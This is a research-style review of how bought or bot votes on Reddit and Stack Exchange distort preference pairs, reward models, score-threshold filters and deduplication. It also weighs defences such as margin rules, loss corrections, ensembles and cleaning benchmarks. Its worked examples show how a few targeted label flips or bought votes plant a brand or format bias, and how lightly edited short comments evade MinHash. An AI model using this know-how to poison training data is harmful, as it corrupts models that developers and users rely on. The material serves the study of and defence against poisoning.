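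The closest evidence comes from an experiment on Stack Overflow, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) report giving one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions between June and October 2022. Their final sample had 22,856 questions, including controls. After four weeks, the upvoted questions had gained no more votes from other users than the controls had. The estimated difference was −0.009 votes per question, with a standard error of 0.013.

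This is good evidence against a large cascade, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the size that Glenski and Weninger found. The control questions on Stack Overflow gained an average of only 0.07 net votes, so an 11% increase would have been less than 0.01 votes, too small for this experiment to detect. Another table in the paper is hard to reconcile with the result. In that table, the upvoted questions had 0.218 more total votes than the controls, although the experimental votes alone should have added at least 1.

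The upvotes did make questions that started without an answer 7.9 percentage points more likely to get one. People whose questions received an upvote were also 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's question within four weeks. Developers turn Stack Exchange answers into preference pairs, so a false vote on a question can add genuine text to a training set even if it attracts no further votes.

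In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested awards instead of votes on Reddit. From April 2025 to January 2026, they gave paid badges to randomly selected users. Some badges came from an account that looked human and others from an obvious bot. The awards didn't lead recipients to write more, and their later contributions didn't attract more votes. This suggests that a small reward has little effect on the author, but the experiment didn't test how a vote affects the post that receives it.

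*Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on ranking. The researchers recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's site-wide feed of trending posts, every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. In a sample of 10,000 posts, having twice as many votes from the previous ten minutes was associated with 161% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next check. Activity fell sharply for posts below rank 80. Rank and votes still appear to reinforce each other, although the study was observational.

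A typical post in the sample received about 360 votes every ten minutes, so five false votes would add only 1.4% to that number and would hardly matter. They could have a much larger effect on a post with a score of 1 in a small subreddit. Bought stars on GitHub seem to promote a project only briefly, as a later section describes.

Simulated readers cannot replace a new experiment. *Bias Cascade* (2026) had a language model play 12 readers voting in turn on a comment about library opening hours. The model had information that an initial upvote should lead to more upvotes, but all 12 simulated readers upvoted the comment whether its score started at 1, 0 or −1.

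### Distortion without bots

Honest votes can also push a score away from what readers would prefer if they saw everything under equal conditions. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, studied three such influences on Stack Exchange: an answer's position, its author's reputation and the votes it already has. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on differences in, say, early votes that are unrelated to the answer's quality. Compared with these estimates, a simple regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the influence of position by a factor of up to 1.9 and the influence of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2.

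The method depends on assumptions that the data can't fully test. If they hold, studies that only correlate early and late votes make herding look about twice as strong as it is, and much of the apparent herding comes from better answers attracting more votes throughout.

Posting time also affects a comment's score. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) compared real votes on replies in Reddit mental health communities with a simulation in which voters arrive at a steady rate and choose at random among the comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation because they were available for longer, but the real early comments did even better. The extra votes probably come from their position near the top, though herding would produce a similar pattern.

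The same item can get very different scores. Dev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. In a more extreme example, bot copies of YouTube comments averaged 27 likes, while the originals averaged 707. Scores also depend on voters' taste, since they may reward a joke over a correct answer, or a long answer over an equally good short one.

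### How much of a score is quality?

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) compared Reddit scores with preferences that nobody had influenced. Players of an online game saw two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. They made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the higher-scoring image, where guessing would give 50%. When one image was in the bottom half of its subreddit by score and the other in the top 5%, the figure rose to nearly 90%. The true agreement may be somewhat higher than 68%, because a narrow majority among 50 players can be due to chance. But every pair included at least one high-scoring image, because the researchers left out pairs of low-scoring images after test players complained that these were too hard.

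Stoddard's estimates are more favourable to scores. He defined a post's quality as the number of votes it would have received if every post had been equally visible, and estimated it from the votes each post received at different positions. Its correlation with the actual score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. These figures leave out posts that were ignored from the start. On Hacker News, only about 1,500 of 5,000 submissions reached the main ranking. The method also treats every vote as sincere, so fifty bought upvotes would raise a post's estimated quality along with its score.

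If text works like images, a label based on scores will disagree with independent readers in about a third of pairs, even when few votes are false. Across a whole dataset, false votes probably add much less error than this ordinary disagreement, since Reddit cancels perhaps one or two votes for every hundred upvotes. But false votes are concentrated on the items that somebody paid to promote, where they all push the score in the same direction.

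A large gap in scores is therefore much better evidence of a preference than a small one. The widely separated pairs used by Kim and colleagues resemble those in the comparison where players agreed with Reddit nearly 90% of the time. WorldPM's many close pairs are more like the ones the test players found too hard. If the size of the gap nevertheless made little difference to WorldPM's results, this may be because 15 million pairs are enough for many random errors to cancel out. Errors from votes bought for the same kind of content would not cancel out.

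## What do false votes do to a reward model or a quality filter?

False votes can reverse the labels of preference pairs in a reward model's training data, or create pairs that would otherwise not exist. The damage depends largely on what the wrong labels have in common. Scattered errors weaken the preferences the model learns, but far fewer errors can reverse a preference if they all favour the same thing.

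### Errors scattered at random

Suppose readers prefer a polite answer to an equally informative rude one 90% of the time. A reward model trained on plenty of honestly labeled pairs will score the polite answer higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, because the sigmoid of 2.20 is 0.90.

Now suppose that false votes flip 5% of all labels, regardless of content. The polite answer keeps 95% of its wins and gains 5% of its losses:

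0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The learned gap shrinks to ln(0.86 / 0.14), or about 1.82. The model still prefers politeness, but a little less strongly. In general, if false votes flip a share e of the labels, a true preference p appears in the data as:

e + (1 − 2e) × p

This moves every preference towards 50%, but reverses none unless e is above one half. Even if false votes flipped 40% of the labels, the 90% preference would appear as 58%, and the model would still score the polite answer 0.32 higher.

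Randomly flipping 5% of the labels brings every preference 10% closer to 50%, so a developer needs about 23% more pairs to detect a weak preference as reliably as before. This may be a minor problem when the votes are free.

### Errors that favour one feature

Now suppose a feature is rare, such as the name of a particular knife brand. In 2% of pairs, one answer names the brand and the other doesn't. Honest readers slightly dislike it, so the answer with the brand wins 40% of these pairs. The reward model learns to subtract about 0.41 from the score of an answer that names the brand, because ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41.

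The brand's marketing agency then buys enough votes to win half of these pairs outright. In the other half, the brand still wins 40%:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

The learned reward for the brand has gone from slightly negative to clearly positive. It is now ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about +0.85.

In a dataset of a million pairs, the brand appears in 20,000, and the agency bought votes in 10,000 of those, or 1% of the dataset. The brand would have won 4,000 of the 10,000 anyway, so only 6,000 labels are wrong. If the same 6,000 errors were scattered at random, the gap for politeness would shrink only from 2.20 to 2.14. Buying enough votes to win one sixth of the brand's pairs, or 0.33% of the dataset, would have been enough for the brand to win half of its pairs overall.

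A developer who checked only the model's overall accuracy would probably miss the change. On honestly labeled test pairs that include the brand, the model's agreement with readers would fall from 60% to 40%. Those pairs make up 2% of the test, so overall accuracy would drop by 0.4 percentage points. If the test pairs came from the same site and included the same false votes, accuracy would rise slightly.

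The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in the brand name. Real answers differ in many ways, so a model trained on bought votes might learn to favor something else the promoted comments share, such as a confident tone. But marketers who buy votes for comments about one product produce errors much more like those in the brand example than like random flips. The rarer the product's name, the fewer labels they need to change.

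### Two votes to pass a filter

A quality filter with a score threshold is easier to influence. *Dolma*, for example, keeps Reddit comments with a score of at least 3. Comments start at 1, so two upvotes are enough to admit a comment that nobody else has voted on, and 1,000 bought votes could admit 500 such comments. One downvote can remove a comment with a score of exactly 3.

Each admitted comment has little effect, however. At *Dolma*'s minimum length of 500 characters, 500 comments come to roughly 60,000 tokens, less than a millionth of its Reddit text. The model also learns to predict the words of these comments, as it does with every other document, without learning that anyone approved of them.

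A classifier such as DCLM's, with about 200,000 positive examples, is harder to influence. Suppose a campaign gets 200 of its own answers into those examples, all containing a certain word. If 2,000 honest examples already contain the word, its frequency rises only from 1% to 1.1%. If only 20 do, the word becomes 11 times as common among the positive examples, and the classifier may treat it as a strong sign of good text. But the classifier averages over all the words on a page, so one appearance in 500 words has little effect and could change the outcome only for pages already close to the cutoff. Even this would require the campaign to write the top answer in 200 separate threads.

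### How much disagreement can a reward model take?

Preference data from honest raters already contains far more disagreement than a 5% error rate would add. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the workers they hired, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

To test how this affects reward models, the researchers trained ten of them on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. All ten trained on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the score each model gave the answer marked as worse from the score it gave the other answer, then averaged the ten results. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, so the models tended to score the answer marked as worse higher, even though they had trained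 on that label.

This fits the calculation for random errors, since the models learned the general pattern and did not just memorise the exceptions. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive average gap, in 54.4% of those with a gap near zero and in 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gap. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the training pairs with the most negative gaps, or only on the next tenth, got worse at judging the separate set.

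Nobody flipped these labels deliberately, so the true number of errors is unknown. Some of the 25% may reflect real minority preferences, and GPT-4's judgments have their own biases.

### Attacks with a chosen target

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied deliberate mislabeling. Their attacker can't edit any responses but can flip a limited number of labels to raise or lower the rewards of chosen targets. Some attacks calculate which flips would change the trained model most, while others flip labels on pairs that resemble the target.

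The researchers tested the attacks on safety training for a language model, simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations. In many cases, the best attack succeeded almost every time after flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels. In the safety test, flipping 0.3% was enough, and the poisoned reward model also had a significant effect on the language model trained with it. Existing defences against other kinds of data poisoning did not work consistently, and in the safety test they hardly reduced the attack's success.

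Someone who buys votes has less control than this attacker. The buyer can't choose which replies a developer will pair, and may need many votes to overcome a large lead among honest voters. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker also knows the whole dataset. However, flipping pairs that resemble the target often worked as well as more elaborate calculations. A marketer does something similar without planning to, because all the promoted comments mention the same product.

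An experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, is closer to the brand example. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated, and removed every pair containing the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, and labelled the formatted answer as preferred. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model should choose the formatted answer about half the time.

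| Biased pairs added | Bold answer preferred | List answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

UltraFeedback supplied 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% at most about 100. With 200 test pairs, the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% for bold text could be chance, but the rise from 51.0% to 71.5% for lists is much too large to be chance.

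The experiment made it unusually easy for the model to learn from the false votes. The pairs differed in only one feature, which never happens with real web comments, and the researchers had removed all the honest pairs that might have counteracted the false ones. A real dataset would contain plenty of honest pairs with bold text or lists, because both are so common. It might contain none with the name of a new product, so a company using false votes to promote one could face conditions similar to those in the experiment.

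Mixing in other data doesn't necessarily correct the effect of false votes on a rare feature. Zhang and colleagues describe a collection of 700,000 preference pairs that combines SHP's Reddit votes with seven other datasets, and developers have used it to train several strong open reward models. If a brand appears only in the Reddit pairs, the other datasets make it a smaller share of the collection, but they don't change how often the comment that mentions it is preferred.

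Further training can also exaggerate a reward model's bias. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five answers to each prompt, used their reward models to pick the best and worst, and trained the language model on those pairs. The language model began to use more bold text and lists, especially when the reward model favoured both. The increase was larger when they repeated the process, with the updated model writing new answers each round. Adding a list is easier than writing a better answer, so the language model can quickly earn a higher reward that way.

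### One vote or eleven

The best evidence that false votes are not a cause for alarm comes from WorldPM, the collection of 15 million StackExchange pairs. If one or two false votes often decided a label, the pairs with the narrowest margins should be the least reliable. Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in net score and compared reward models trained on each group. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model judged correctly. PPE-Objective consists of questions with checkable answers.

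| Test | 1–2 votes apart | 3–5 apart | 6–10 apart | 11 or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

The team concluded that the margin makes no significant difference. This slightly oversimplifies the results. The model trained on the closest pairs scored 5.3 points lower than the one trained on the widest pairs on RewardBench and 4.1 points higher on RM-Bench, though it did about as well overall. If false votes had decided a large share of the closest pairs, the model trained on them should have done clearly worse on most of the tests. A lead of one or two votes on StackExchange therefore usually contains useful information.

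We can learn much less about bots from this result. These tests count how often a reward model scores the right answer higher, and random errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, so a few per cent of random flips would hardly affect the results. Bought votes for a particular brand could also go unnoticed unless the test questions involved that brand. Wide margins can also be false, since someone who buys fifty votes for an answer can put it in the group with a difference of 11 or more. The team didn't repeat the comparison on Reddit, where the votes trained a much weaker reward model.

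WorldPM also shows how honest data can correct a misleading pattern. Longer replies tend to get more votes. Early in training, the reward model judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer reply had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second gradually rose. The model had learned to favour length and needed many exceptions to learn what else mattered. StackExchange has plenty of good short replies, but it may have too few honest comparisons involving an obscure brand to correct false votes for it.

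None of these teams worked with votes that a platform had identified as false. A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same threads, one using the scores from before the site cancelled such votes and the other using the scores from after, and compare the two models. Reddit, which cancels false votes every day, may well have the necessary records.

### When popular text makes a worse model

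A filter that relies on votes can fail even if all the votes are genuine. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, using posts from Twitter (now X). From a collection of a million posts, they classed as junk those that were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. For comparison, they took posts longer than 100 tokens with no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

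The researchers continued pretraining four small language models on either short, popular posts or long, ignored ones, then gave each model the same short course of instruction training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B answered 57.2% correctly after training on the short, popular posts and 72.1% after training on the long, ignored ones. A version trained on neither set scored 77.2%. The models most often failed by answering without working through the question first.

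Short posts might be bad training material however popular they are, so the researchers also tested the effects of length and popularity separately. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on the science questions and on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

| How they selected posts | Science questions | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 reactions | 54.1 | 70.2 |
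| No reactions | 70.7 | 83.9 |
| Shorter than 30 tokens | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| Longer than 100 tokens | 75.2 | 90.1 |

The popularity of the tweets harmed reasoning more than their shortness did, but shortness did more harm to the handling of long texts. A developer who selected tweets by their reactions would have ended up with the worse training data. SantaCoder's star threshold failed in a similar way, whereas DCLM's classifier, which learned partly from upvoted explanations, worked well. Votes seem more useful on a forum where people reward explanations than on a site where they reward quick jokes or exaggerated claims.

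Xing and colleagues don't separate genuine reactions from automated ones, so the study doesn't measure the effect of bots. Replies also count towards the 500, and some of them must have been hostile. The study also compares two extremes, roughly the most popular 3% of posts and posts that nobody reacted to. When the popular posts made up 20% of the mixture, the science score was 71.2%, less than a point below the score with none. Web corpora are far more varied, and a few popular tweets among trillions of tokens would probably do little harm.

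The damage was hard to undo. After the researchers gave the model ten times as many instruction examples, its science score was still 17.3 points below the original model's.

Text written to plant a behaviour in a model can work in smaller amounts. Xing and colleagues cite research in which manipulating 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough, and the effect survived later training. False votes could help such an attack by getting the text past a quality filter.

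### Requiring a larger lead

The simplest remedy is to ignore pairs with close scores. Suppose a promoted reply is three votes behind its rival. If any difference counts, four bought upvotes reverse the label. Kim and colleagues required a lead of 15 points for their replies to people in crisis, and under that rule it takes 18. A ratio gives less protection when scores are low. Under the two-to-one ratio that SHP's builders suggest, two bought votes turn a tie at 2 into a usable pair with scores of 4 and 2.

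This remedy assumes only that nobody has bought many false votes for the same item, not that false votes are random. It also throws away close pairs with honest votes, though such pairs worked well in the StackExchange test.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had more success with a different kind of margin. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, calculated the difference between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest differences. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a language model based on Llama 2 7B. As judged by GPT-4, its answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 89.8% of the time, compared with 80.1% when the reward model was trained on all the pairs and at best 80.5% when it was trained on a random selection.

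The 89.8% came from keeping 60% of the data, the best of several proportions tried. This doesn't contradict the StackExchange result, because the difference between a reward model's scores shows how differently it rates two answers, while a difference in votes also depends on how many people read the thread.

The method can miss false votes because Lin and colleagues filter pairs by the size of the score difference, ignoring which answer scored higher. If bought votes have put a plainly bad answer ahead of a good one, the reward model may give the two very different scores, and the filter will then keep the pair with its wrong label. The filter is better suited to removing near-ties that a worker decided almost by chance.

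### Correcting the loss for random errors

Developers can also change the training loss to allow for wrong labels. Let L(d) be the ordinary loss when the labelled winner leads by d, so L(d) = −ln sigmoid(d). If random errors have flipped a known share e of the labels, the corrected loss is:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(d) − e × L(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss with the right labels. In the politeness example, the observed preference is 86%, and the corrected loss leads the model to the true preference of 90%, since (0.86 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.90.

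The formula works only if the errors are random and go in both directions, but the agency's false votes always made the brand win. In the brand example, 0.6% of all labels are wrong, and the brand wins 70% of its pairs. The correction gives (0.70 − 0.006) / (1 − 0.012), or about 0.702, so the model favours the brand slightly more than it would without the correction. The error rate for the brand's own pairs is 30%, and using that rate instead gives (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.60) = 1, so the model would learn that readers always prefer the brand.

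Another approach is to replace each yes-or-no label with the probability that a reader would prefer the answer. Lin and colleagues show that the loss should ideally use these probabilities, but collecting them is expensive. For an evenly balanced pair, a developer would need 97 judgments to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Vote totals can't replace those judgments, because many voters won't have read both answers.

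### Letting reward models vote

In *Secrets of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues used their ten reward models as an ensemble, combining the models' judgments. They reversed labels that contradicted the ensemble's average score and softened labels where that score showed no clear preference. They also changed the loss to require a larger gap in reward where the score showed a stronger preference. They report more stable training and better final language models.

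This works only if the ensemble has learned the right preference from the data it is checking. In the brand example, all ten models would train on the agency's votes and learn to favour the brand. They would then flag as wrong the 6,000 pairs that the brand had lost, all of which have honest labels. Reversing those labels would make the brand win every pair it appears in. For the method to work, honest labels must outnumber false ones wherever a given feature matters, though the errors don't have to be perfectly random.

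Reward models trained on other data don't have this problem, unless they learned from the same false votes. The WorldPM team used two strong reward models from elsewhere to filter 2 million StackExchange pairs, then trained on the pairs that remained. Compared with training on all the pairs, this raised the PPE-Objective score from 63.2 to 65.5 but lowered the RewardBench score from 85.9 to 85.7. Discarding data therefore helped only a little, at least on a site where the votes are already fairly good. The same kind of filter helped much more with Quora's votes.

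Binghai Wang was the first author of both papers. The 2024 paper treats labels that conflict with reward models' predictions as probable mistakes, an assumption the WorldPM team later gave up.

A developer who knows which feature to worry about can use a more targeted method. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for an answer's quality and one for its formatting. During training, they penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or the number of lists. Afterwards they used only the quality score. An ordinary reward model chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the version with a list 92.5% of the time. The new method reduced these figures to 50.5% and 53.0%, and the model did about as well as before on other tests.

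Deleting every pair that contained either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. The two-output method doesn't assume random errors, but it would work against a campaign only if the developer had already noticed the phrase or brand the campaign was promoting.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Yeh and Li applied each method to four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data with DPO. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers.

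Eight of the methods use a language model or reward models to find suspect labels. The other five use simpler signs of quality, such as whether a prompt is complex or helps a language model predict the answer. Most methods come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The table shows the average reward for some of them. The figures are comparable only within a column.

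| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Models trained on the same data, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
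| Models trained on the same data, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Cleaning often lowered the average reward. Across all 13 methods and four datasets, the reward rose in only 22 of 52 cases. The only method that raised it on every dataset was removing the pairs that a majority of six public reward models rejected. But when Yeh and Li tried that method with four other language models, it lowered the average reward in 5 of 16 cases.

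Removing suspect pairs gave a higher reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li found many poor prompts among 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is likely to be good, so flipping the label doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were also correct. Removal has a similar advantage for a developer who suspects bought votes, because removing an honest pair by mistake loses one pair, while flipping it by mistake adds a false label to the data.

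The benchmark also included rDPO, a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels. On the uncleaned data, rDPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 compared with 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. Even when trained on pairs cleaned by the majority vote, it scored below ordinary DPO trained on uncleaned data. These results give little reason to expect that changing the loss will make cleaning unnecessary, though they don't show how well rDPO handles a known amount of noise, since nobody had added any.

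Reward models both cleaned the data and rated the results, which may favour the majority vote. Yeh and Li kept the rating model out of the group of six and checked their results with other rating models, but reward models are often trained on similar data and may share the same biases. They also used GPT-4o to compare answers from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. They counted ties in favour of cleaning, so a figure above 50% doesn't necessarily mean an improvement.

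None of the four datasets consists of web votes, and nobody knows which of their labels are wrong. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method led to a better-rated language model, but not how many errors it found or how many good labels it threw away. Yeh and Li suggest a future benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. For forum data, checking which answer is better would not be enough, because honest voters sometimes prefer the worse one.

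## Does removing duplicate text solve the problem?

Comment-copying bots fill the web with repeated text. Developers already remove repeated text when they build a pretraining corpus, a standard step called deduplication. It works well on web pages, but settings chosen for web pages miss many lightly edited comments. Even a perfect tool would delete only the text, and the developer would still have to decide what to do about the votes.

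### Exact hashing

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts always get the same number, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the number. A program can therefore hash every document once and keep one document for each number, without comparing documents with each other.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed duplicate text from twelve years of Common Crawl web pages. Exact hashing alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But a bot can defeat exact hashing by adding an emoji, so an altered copy could survive *Dolma*'s removal of exact duplicates.

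### MinHash

Developers usually find near-duplicates with MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings used for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the AI company Hugging Face.

The program first splits each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. FineWeb's shingles are five words long, so a 20-word comment has 16 of them: words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6, and so on up to words 16 to 20. The overlap between two texts is their Jaccard similarity:

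s = shingles found in both texts / different shingles found in either text

Calculating s for every pair of documents would take far too long, so the program makes a short signature for each document by hashing all its shingles and keeping only the smallest number. The hash function in effect shuffles the shingles, so every shingle in a pair of documents has the same chance of getting the smallest number. The two signatures match when the shingle with the smallest number is in both documents, so the chance of a match is s.

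FineWeb's program repeats this with 112 different hash functions and divides the 112 results into 14 bands of 8. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one band. This step is called locality-sensitive hashing, and it lets the program look up documents that share a band instead of comparing every pair. With b bands of r numbers each, the probability of a match follows in three steps:

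- All r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r.
- No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

At s = 0.75, FineWeb's settings give a match probability of 1 − (1 − 0.75^8)^14, or about 77%. The probability is 56% at s = 0.70 and 98.8% at s = 0.85. The program then groups matching documents, including any linked only through a third document, and keeps one from each group at random.

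### One changed word in a short comment

Suppose a bot copies a 20-word comment and replaces one word in the middle. The replaced word appears in five of the comment's 16 shingles, so the other 11 stay the same. The two comments have 21 distinct shingles in total, so s = 11/21, or 0.52. FineWeb's settings would match them only about 8% of the time, although 19 of the 20 words are identical.

The table shows the same calculation for other changes. It assumes that no shingle occurs twice in a comment.

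| Length and change | Shingles shared | s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words, last word replaced | 15 of 17 | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| 20 words, one middle word replaced | 11 of 21 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 20 words, two middle words replaced, well apart | 6 of 26 | 0.23 | 0.01% |
| 39 words, one middle word replaced | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 90 words, one middle word replaced | 81 of 91 | 0.89 | 99.9% |

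Deduplication methods tuned for web pages miss many short comments that a reader would immediately recognise as copies. They do much better on long comments. *Dolma* kept only comments of at least 500 characters, or roughly 90 words, so MinHash would have caught most lightly edited copies among them.

Many developers check MinHash's matches with a second, more precise measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that starts with exact hashing, uses MinHash to find possible matches, and then counts how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. By that measure, the two 20-word comments are 95% the same. But the check applies only to pairs that MinHash has found, so it can reject false matches but can't recover missed ones.

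Shorter shingles and a lower threshold would help. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* used runs of nine characters and a similarity threshold of 0.5 for stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction. In a 110-character comment, replacing a five-letter word with another of the same length would change 13 of the 102 shingles, leaving s at about 0.77, well above the threshold. However, these settings would also be more likely to match comments that different people wrote independently.

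Comments of fewer than five words have no five-word shingles. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes a large collection of code, applies MinHash shingles only to files with at least five tokens. For a two-word reply, exact hashing may be the only one of these text-matching methods that makes sense.

### Clustering by meaning

A bot operator can also rewrite the whole comment. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, reports that MinHash caught near-copies of short claims but missed paraphrases. The paper therefore also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

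SemDeDup is a widely used method of this kind. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which used it on texts about manufacturing, describes three steps. A language model first turns each document into an embedding. A clustering program then sorts the embeddings into groups, so that the next step compares only documents in the same group. Finally, SemDeDup removes any document that is closer than a set distance to another in its group. MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the manufacturing texts.

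The main difficulty is choosing how close two texts must be to count as duplicates. Developers often measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. When Li, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs at different levels of similarity, 37.5% of the pairs even between 0.99 and 1.00 weren't really duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for rewritten programming problems in training data, suggests a practical cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6. The two studies used different texts for different purposes, so a developer can't simply reuse a threshold from another project.

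Li, Zhou and colleagues reduced the false positives to 28.03% by requiring more evidence. Each similar document adds points to a document's total, and the program removes the document only if the total passes a threshold. In the version they report, a match in the highest range adds 8 points and the threshold is 10, so a single match isn't enough. This protects specialised pages that happen to resemble one other page. It would also protect a comment that a bot had copied once.

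### What deduplication does for pretraining

Most of the evidence for deduplication comes from pretraining. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on text with and without duplicates. The models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

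Removing more duplicates isn't always better. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 snapshots of the web, taken between 2013 and 2024. They first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of that text did little better than one trained on text with the duplicates still in it. They then tried removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced a clearly better model.

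To find out why, they looked at a 2013 snapshot from which the first method had removed about 90% of the text. They trained one model on the text the method had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The pages the method had kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages tend to stay online and appear in later snapshots, while junk is often unique.

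Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from deleting groups of duplicates with hundreds of thousands of copies each. Removing groups of fewer than about 100 copies may do harm. If they are right, a bot's two or three copies of a comment are the kind of duplication that matters least for pretraining.

Large projects also accept that they will miss small groups of copies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes dividing 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and running MinHash on each part separately. If the developers assigned documents at random, two near-copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. The method would still reduce a group of 100,000 copies to a few dozen, but it would keep both copies in most pairs.

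The damage from the repeats that remain depends on how many times each text is repeated. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) filled 10% of the training text with repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. A moderate number did the most harm. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when it saw each repeated document roughly 100 to 150 times. It then performed only as well as a model trained on unrepeated text with about two thirds of the computing power. Copied comments probably make up far less than 10% of a web corpus, and commercial models are much larger, so this figure doesn't measure the harm from bots.

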